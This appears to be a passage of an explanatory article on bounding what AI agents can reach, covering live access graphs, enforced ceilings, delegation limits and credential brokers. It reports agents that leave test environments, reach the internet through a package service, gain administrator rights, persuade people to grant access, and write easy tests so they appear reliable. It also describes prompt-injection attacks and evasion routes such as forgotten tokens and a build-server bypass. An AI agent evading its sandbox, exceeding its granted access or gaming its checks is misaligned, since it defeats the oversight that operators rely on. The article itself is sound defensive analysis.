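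Connections inside other companies are even harder to track. In November, WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers, confirmed that a security researcher's agent had left its test environment and obtained customer data from an internal WorkOS sales application. Help Net Security reports that the researcher hadn't intended this and that WorkOS acknowledged detecting the requests late. The researcher's logs might have shown requests to an unfamiliar address, but only WorkOS could have seen what that address gave access to. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, when it took nine days to recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

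A company may not know what has happened to its own keys if a supplier holds them. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has appeared in a breach, issues keys to its customers through a Microsoft gateway. Microsoft found a flaw in the gateway on 18 November and closed the access path the next day, but this didn't cancel any keys that attackers had already taken. According to iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw*, the service could not confirm whether its keys were among them. It let customers decide whether to replace their keys, because a forced change would have broken their software. Microsoft later extended its warning to secrets in a separate store, if the gateway referred to them. Troy Hunt, the founder, thinks the flaw probably had no effect on his service, but he nearly missed the warning among routine emails. This case didn't depend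 on an AI agent, and a live graph of connections would not have shown whether the keys had been taken either.

Tracking can also miss employees' private accounts, as the screenshot leaks on GitHub showed. Help from people can be just as hard to detect. If an agent persuades an administrator to change a setting, the audit log records only the administrator's action. The agent's request may be in a chat that nobody has linked to the run, or there may be no written record if they spoke by phone.

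These edges accumulate because no later scan picks them up. Suppose one in ten of the company's six new edges an hour leaves no record, and these unrecorded edges all stay open through the day. After eight hours, the live graph is missing 4.8 of them, plus an average of about 0.7 edges that are waiting for the next scan. Scanning every minute instead of every 15 would cut the 0.7 to about 0.05 and leave the 4.8 unchanged. So once a team scans every few minutes, it will gain more from adding sources of records than from scanning faster. The team can measure the missing share in a rehearsal by creating a few edges of each type and counting how many appear in the live graph.

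### The case for tracking

Tracking is still worth doing even when it is too slow to stop the first harmful use. Suppose the coding agent uses the forgotten hosting token in 3% of its 200 runs a year. Without tracking, the company should expect six such runs a year. If the live graph reveals the token the first time and the team cancels it before the next run, the expected number falls to about one. This reduction is a large gain if each use does a little damage, such as exposing a few records, but a much smaller one if the first use deletes the production database.

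A new connection can also prompt a new estimate. At 10:09 in the example, the agent's reach jumps from 6 systems to 29, and a team that sees this can pause the run without first knowing whether the agent intends to use the token. A report at the end of the day would give the same number too late for the team to act on it.

After an incident, the team can use a live graph to see where to look. Help Net Security advises checking what a compromised account created while its key was exposed, because new keys, accounts and roles can outlast the old key. The graph would list them and show which programs rely on the exposed key, so the team could replace it with less risk of breaking something. That makes revocation faster, which improves the chance of cutting off access in time in the next incident.

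Some hostile agents are easy to detect. The group that took just under three hours had made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Microsoft says ARTEX's rapid retries and bursts of varied requests stand out in logs, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may be harder to detect, as Help Net Security reports. A company's own agent may already be harder to detect, because if it finds a working key and signs in once, the login record looks like ordinary work.

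Decoys can reveal activity that ordinary logs miss. Amazon runs a network of fake services, and in November they received requests containing the working memory of attackers' agents, about a month after the campaign began on 3 October. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the records named hundreds of targets and that Amazon notified customers who might have been affected. The agents hadn't necessarily got into every target they listed, so investigators still had to check which ones had been breached.

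### A lower bound on reach

If the team removes edges that have stopped working, the live graph gives a lower bound:

reach in the live graph ⊆ actual reach

The agent can reach everything in the live graph, and perhaps more. At the company with 40 systems, the live graph might include 6 systems, while the upper bound calculated before the run is those 40 systems plus the new server. The true reach could be anywhere between these two figures, and better tracking can raise only the lower one.

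A lower bound is enough when a decision requires only that the agent can reach at least a certain number of systems. If the company bars coding agents from reaching more than 10 systems, a live count of 29 is enough to justify stopping the run, whatever the graph has missed. The count is also enough to start an investigation, since every system included in it needs checking.

Tracking connections as they appear can be enough for ordinary operation too, if harm is slow or easy to undo. If an agent runs up a cloud bill over several days, the team has time to detect and revoke its access. A company that can restore a deleted database for 48 hours also has time to notice the mistake. The team still needs some other reason to believe that the connections it can't see lead only to harm that is slow or easy to undo.

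But a lower bound can't show that payroll records are out of reach. The live count could be 6 even if a file the agent opened a minute ago contains a forgotten payroll key. The company would need a different kind of evidence before letting the run continue on the assumption that the agent can't reach those records.

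## Do limits on what an agent may hold restore the estimate?

To show that an agent can't reach the payroll records, a team needs an upper bound on its reach. One way to get an upper bound is to choose it in advance and enforce it. A ceiling is a limit on authority that the team sets before the run and that nothing the agent does can raise. While the ceiling holds,

reach in the live graph ⊆ actual reach ⊆ ceiling

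The team then estimates the most the agent could be allowed to reach, without having to predict which keys the agent will find or which accounts it will open. The team also avoids the undecidable question of what access a set of permission rules could eventually allow, because it sets a limit in advance and refuses anything that would exceed it.

Suppose the company with 40 systems sets a ceiling of 8 for its coding agent: the 5 systems in the recorded estimate and 3 staging databases on the hosting platform that some tasks need. The blast radius is then at most 8 of 40 systems, or 20%. An enforcement point, a component outside the model that every protected action must pass through, refuses access to any other system. Instructing the agent to stay within the 8 systems would not create a ceiling.

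### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A team can reduce the maximum blast radius by giving the agent credentials that permit less. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In one reported case, an instruction hidden in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this. But a token that suits one task can block the next, such as fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

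Short lifetimes limit the working credentials an agent leaves behind for later runs. The company's agent left 10 working accounts behind each year and was on course to reach about 100. If each account's credential expired after an hour, an average of only about 0.001 would work at any moment. GitHub already offers tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories. Expiry gives much less protection during the current run. A one-hour token would have been valid throughout the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

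Neither measure affects a credential that the agent finds. The forgotten hosting token in the company's repository still works and still grants broad access, whatever tokens the company now issues.

### Movement beneath a fixed ceiling

An agent's needs change during a run, so a company may want to start it with little access and add more later. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, allow this under one rule:

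active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

Suppose the coding agent starts with 5 systems, then asks for a staging database and the hosting platform. Only the database is among the 8 permitted systems, so the agent now has 6. A good record of passing tests might justify activating all 8, but only a new grant from a person can add a ninth. The blast-radius estimate should therefore be 8, even while only 5 systems are active. Zhang and Zhang insist on a new grant because an agent often produces the evidence of its own reliability. For example, a coding agent could write easy tests and pass them.

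Zhang and Zhang also list the changes that a grant may survive. The enforcement point can suspend the grant if the company replaces the model or the agent saves text from a web page as a standing instruction, even if the agent has stayed within its 8 systems. It can also suspend the grant when the agent moves from testing to deployment, which raises the stakes without changing the agent or its tools. They offer a proof but do not measure how often these suspensions would interrupt useful work.

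Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent keeps a small baseline of access for free and leases anything more from a budget that refills over time. In their example, reading uses 1 unit a minute and writing uses 3, before surcharges, and leases last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The rate rises with repeated requests and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. The rate is 1.5 times the basic one for a session with one of these and 3 times for a session with two. The ceiling prevents the agent from adding the third, however much budget it has left.

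In the simulation, a hidden instruction makes an agent request access to one more private repository every minute. The total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth repository. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to the eight it has. When the agent tries to publish something, the ceiling blocks it because the session has already combined untrusted text with private data. The ceiling also blocks publishing after the access has ended, since the agent may still have the private code in its working memory. The ceiling prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether real agents respond sensibly to such prices.

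The budget also narrows a blast-radius estimate less than it seems to. With 600 units at the start and 5 more each minute, an agent can use at most 3,000 units in eight hours. That is enough for write access to about two systems all day, or to many systems for a few minutes each. Since a deletion takes seconds, the agent's reach over the day can still include everything its owner lets it lease. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise forbidding any access whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for every use.

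### A blast radius that can't grow through delegation

An agent can also hand work to other agents, and a ceiling would be useless if a helper could exceed it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a definition of maximal blast radius that covers this. In simplified notation, for an agent or helper *p*,

BRmax(p) = G(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ limit(p) − used(p)}

G(p) is the set of resources in p's grant, and blast(r) is a score between 0 and 1 that the company gives each resource before the run. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the effects are to undo, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. Each action uses up part of the limit, so the agent can act only on resources in its grant whose score is no higher than what is left.

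Suppose the agent has a limit of 0.9 and has used 0.3. The remaining 0.6 is enough to edit the team document but not to touch the production database. The agent then gives some of the work to a helper, whose limit is by default 70% of the agent's, or 0.63. The 0.3 the agent has already used also counts against the helper's limit. That leaves the helper 0.33, which is too little to edit the document or touch the database.

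The proof that delegation can't increase the blast radius follows the same steps. A helper gets only resources that the agent above it already has. Its limit is no higher than that agent's, and the amount already used is no lower, so it can't have more left to use. Every resource within the helper's blast radius is therefore also within the agent's. The same argument applies to the helper's own helpers, however long the chain.

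A helper must start with the amount already used by the agent that created it. If it started from zero, an agent with only 0.1 left could create a helper with 0.63 left and get it to do what the agent no longer could.

The theorem compares a helper with the agent above it and doesn't add up what several helpers do in parallel. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent gives two purchasing agents a task that permits buying one item. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to reserve the item for one of them before either can order it.

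### How much did enforcement prevent?

Muruaga's software also blocks prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. He tested it on AgentDojo, in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect them. After the agent's first legitimate action, his test inserted the attacker's action itself instead of waiting for the model to fall for an attack. This method is suitable for testing a ceiling, because a ceiling should hold however the model behaves.

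| Type of attack | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data (or money, in banking) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deletion | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Other unwanted changes, such as new calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 609 attacks, 18 succeeded despite enforcement. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's own task, so the rules could not distinguish the two. In the other four, the list of prohibited combinations omitted reading followed by deleting.

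On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, enforcement blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when that list was complete, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair of actions. Of the attacks that needed only a single harmful action, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because the agent had permission for that action. The history of actions also covers only one session, so if an agent copies customer records into a ticket, another agent can email them in a later session without the software connecting the two actions.

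Enforcement also made the agent less useful. Across 949 combinations of a task and a planted attack, the agent completed about 84% of tasks without enforcement. When the software enforced the limits and refused everything that needed approval, the agent completed 70%, a drop of 13.9 percentage points. When the test simulated a person granting those approvals, the drop was 8.6 points. For the company's 200 tasks a year, that would mean about 28 more failures under the stricter setting, or 17 with approvals granted. The drop depends heavily on the type of work. Under the stricter setting, it was 18.8 points in banking but only 4.0 in travel.

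None of this covers a credential that works without going through the enforcement point. Muruaga counts the resources in an agent's grant, and a token the agent finds in a file isn't part of any grant. If the hosting platform accepts the token directly, the calculated maximal blast radius stays the same while the agent's actual reach rises to 28 systems. The theorem is still true, but it no longer covers everything the agent can do. The tests could not have revealed this gap, because every attack went through the enforcement software.

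The other proposals rely on the same condition. Parkinson and colleagues call it coverage soundness, meaning that every route the agent can act through passes through the component that issues its credentials. They consider it their most demanding assumption and exclude undeclared credentials from their guarantees. Zhang and Zhang likewise assume that the enforcement point checks every protected effect.

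### Checking what a provider delivered

A ceiling also has to cover accounts and servers that did not exist when the company set it. Zhu and Wang divide the acquisition of such a resource into six steps, which a broker outside the model controls. If the coding agent needs a server for running tests, the steps are:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for a server, and the broker checks that the task allows one.
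2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota that the order will use.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order, with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider delivers the server, and the broker keeps its credentials where the agent can't use them.
5. **Resolve.** The broker finds out from the provider what the server can actually do, including its role, its network access and whether it can pass access on.
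6. **Activate.** The broker adds the server to everything already active under the same controller and checks the total against the limits. If the total is acceptable, the agent gets a handle, which works only through the broker.

The broker checks again each time the agent uses the handle. Since the agent never holds the server's real credential, it can't paste that credential into a ticket for other agents to use.

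A valid payment record can't replace the last two steps, because it doesn't show what authority the provider delivered. If a harmless server and a dangerous one have identical records, any check that uses only the record must either approve the dangerous server or refuse the harmless one. Zhu and Wang prove this for payment records in general. The broker needs either evidence of the authority delivered or a guarantee from the provider about the most authority it could deliver.

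No spending cap would prevent their example of four free workers, so the broker has to limit the number of workers. It counts them by who ultimately controls them, so a new name or a new grant doesn't restart the count. A refund doesn't free up a place either. Suppose the limit is one active credential, and the agent returns its first for a refund and orders another. The broker keeps counting the first credential, and keeps the second in quarantine, until the provider proves that the first no longer works.

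The guarantees rest on 11 assumptions. The broker must handle every order, delivery and protected use. If a provider sends a working credential straight to a mailbox that the agent can read, the credential is never quarantined. The provider's information must be authentic and either cover everything relevant or allow a safe upper bound. The broker must also be able to identify who controls each account, and it must check and accept each use in one indivisible step.

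Zhu and Wang's software accepted all 20 harmless test cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers, both harmless runs finished and none of 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. The tests used prepared cases, with no language model choosing actions and no outside provider. They are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but they don't show how often a real company could meet the assumptions.

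The information needed for the fifth step may be hard to get. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from public sources, mostly specifications for payments and for communication between agents. These items lacked 1,230 (99%) of the 1,248 pieces of evidence they looked for. A company would have to get most of this evidence from the providers' systems or work it out itself.

### Eight systems or 28?

At the company with 40 systems, Muruaga's rules would keep any helpers within the coding agent's grant, and Zhu and Wang's broker would hold new servers in quarantine until it had checked them. Neither would put the forgotten hosting token in quarantine, because the agent found it without ordering anything. Whether the ceiling of 8 holds depends on which routes to the hosting platform are open:

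| Route to the hosting platform | Existing systems within reach |
|---|---|
| All traffic from the agent and the systems it can control passes through the enforcement point | At most 8 |
| Other traffic can get there, but the platform accepts requests only from the enforcement point | At most 8 |
| The agent can connect directly, and the platform accepts the token from anywhere | 28 |
| The agent can't connect directly, but the build server can, and the platform accepts the token from anywhere | 28 |

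The last row is easy to miss. If the agent can change the code that the build server runs, it can make the server use the token. The enforcement point would detect only a permitted change to the repository. To keep the ceiling at 8, the company also has to close the build server's direct route.

Some designs that Zhou and Zhang survey keep service credentials with an intermediary, which carries out approved operations without showing the agent the credentials. This works well for keys the company knows about, but the intermediary can't stop the agent from reading a forgotten key left in a file.

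With a ceiling, the company still needs a map, but it has to map every way for traffic to leave the systems the agent can control, rather than every working key the agent might come across, including strangers' keys. There are usually far fewer exits than keys, and the company can close its own exits without anyone else's help, as Irregular could have done in the Gemini test.

But each permitted exit counts for everything the destination will do on the agent's behalf. On 26 May, agents in one of OpenAI's research runs had permitted web access, and the connections that appeared were:

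agent → permitted web access → Hugging Face → agent's own web relay

If an approved address is a relay that can pass requests on to other sites, an agent may be able to reach many more places than the list of approved addresses includes.

### When the boundary fails

An enforcement point is software, so it can have flaws. OpenAI's experience in July is a good argument against relying on only one. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 5 and 6 July, it blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators, removed a shared credential from new research work, and restricted which requests agents could send to the service. These measures reduced what the agents were allowed to do, but none of them fixed another flaw that let agents back onto the internet on 8 July.

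OpenAI also had separate controls on outgoing traffic, and on 9 July they refused an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The indirect route was still open:

agent → outbound controls → refused

agent → package service → internet

There were two layers of protection in the network and only one on the route that the agent used.

Extra layers help if they cover the same route and don't fail together. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use. With two independent layers, the chance that the agent gets through both is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the agent obtains an administrator credential that opens both, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding a third layer that the same credential opens would reduce this only to about 5.1%, so the company would gain much more from using separate credentials.

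OpenAI's report on the incident also concludes that controls must be "robust and independent of one another". OpenAI's plan includes network protections across all its research systems, confined execution with several layers of defence, and regular automated security testing. The company with 40 systems could similarly put the package service behind its own outgoing filter, which would allow connections only to approved registries. A flaw in the package service alone would then not give an agent access to the rest of the internet.

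The agent must also be unable to change the limits as part of its ordinary work. Zhang and Zhang require that changes to the approval rules, the sandbox or the logs go through someone with higher authority. Without this requirement, a coding agent could raise its own limits without finding any flaw if the company keeps the enforcement point's rules in a repository that the agent can edit and new rules take effect without review.

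### The cost in usefulness

A low ceiling will sometimes stop an agent from doing what its user wants. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository. The move may be legitimate, but under their rules a session that has read both untrusted text and private code can't publish anything without an exception from the owner. An attacker can also get the agent to use so much of its budget that too little is left for real work.

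Some of this loss may be avoidable, because an agent can often do the same task with less access. In research that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should first look for a good enough plan that uses only the access it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. In the failing-test example, artificial data might work as well as a copy of another database, in which case the agent wouldn't need access to that database.

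If no such plan exists, the company can let a person raise the ceiling. This makes the agent more useful but weakens the bound. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one developer reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so this isn't the rate at which people approve bad ones. Suppose the person approves one unsuitable request in ten. With 20 unsuitable requests a year, the chance of approving at least one is about 88%, if the decisions are independent.

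Better explanations of access requests might help owners judge them. Parkinson and colleagues propose describing each request with facts from the enforcement software, such as the task and the resources involved. The agent's own account is less trustworthy because a hidden instruction may have shaped it. In their simulated attack, the software also combines 22 requests into one question, which tells the owner that an agent summarising public issues has requested access to 22 private repositories. The combined question is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

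### Why people remain outside the ceiling

An enforcement point that refuses an agent's request to a payroll system can't easily stop an administrator from granting the same request. Zhu and Wang exclude social engineering from their guarantees, and Parkinson and colleagues assume that owners mean well, though they may make mistakes. The 8 systems allowed under the company's ceiling include the issue tracker, where the coding agent can write to someone who controls all 40 systems.

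The company could limit whom the agent may contact. Under the earlier invented figures for people's willingness to help, asking 30 people gave a 79% chance that at least one would help within two days. Asking 3 would lower that to about 14%. But a coding agent that can't write to most of its colleagues is less useful, and one administrator may still be enough to give it new access.

A stricter option is to require administrators to carry out agents' requests through the enforcement point, under the agent's limits instead of their own. The enforcement point would then block a change to the payroll system even if the administrator agreed to it. This works only if the administrator knows that an agent made the request and follows the rule. If the request looks like any other ticket and the administrator uses their own login, the change goes through as the administrator's own work.
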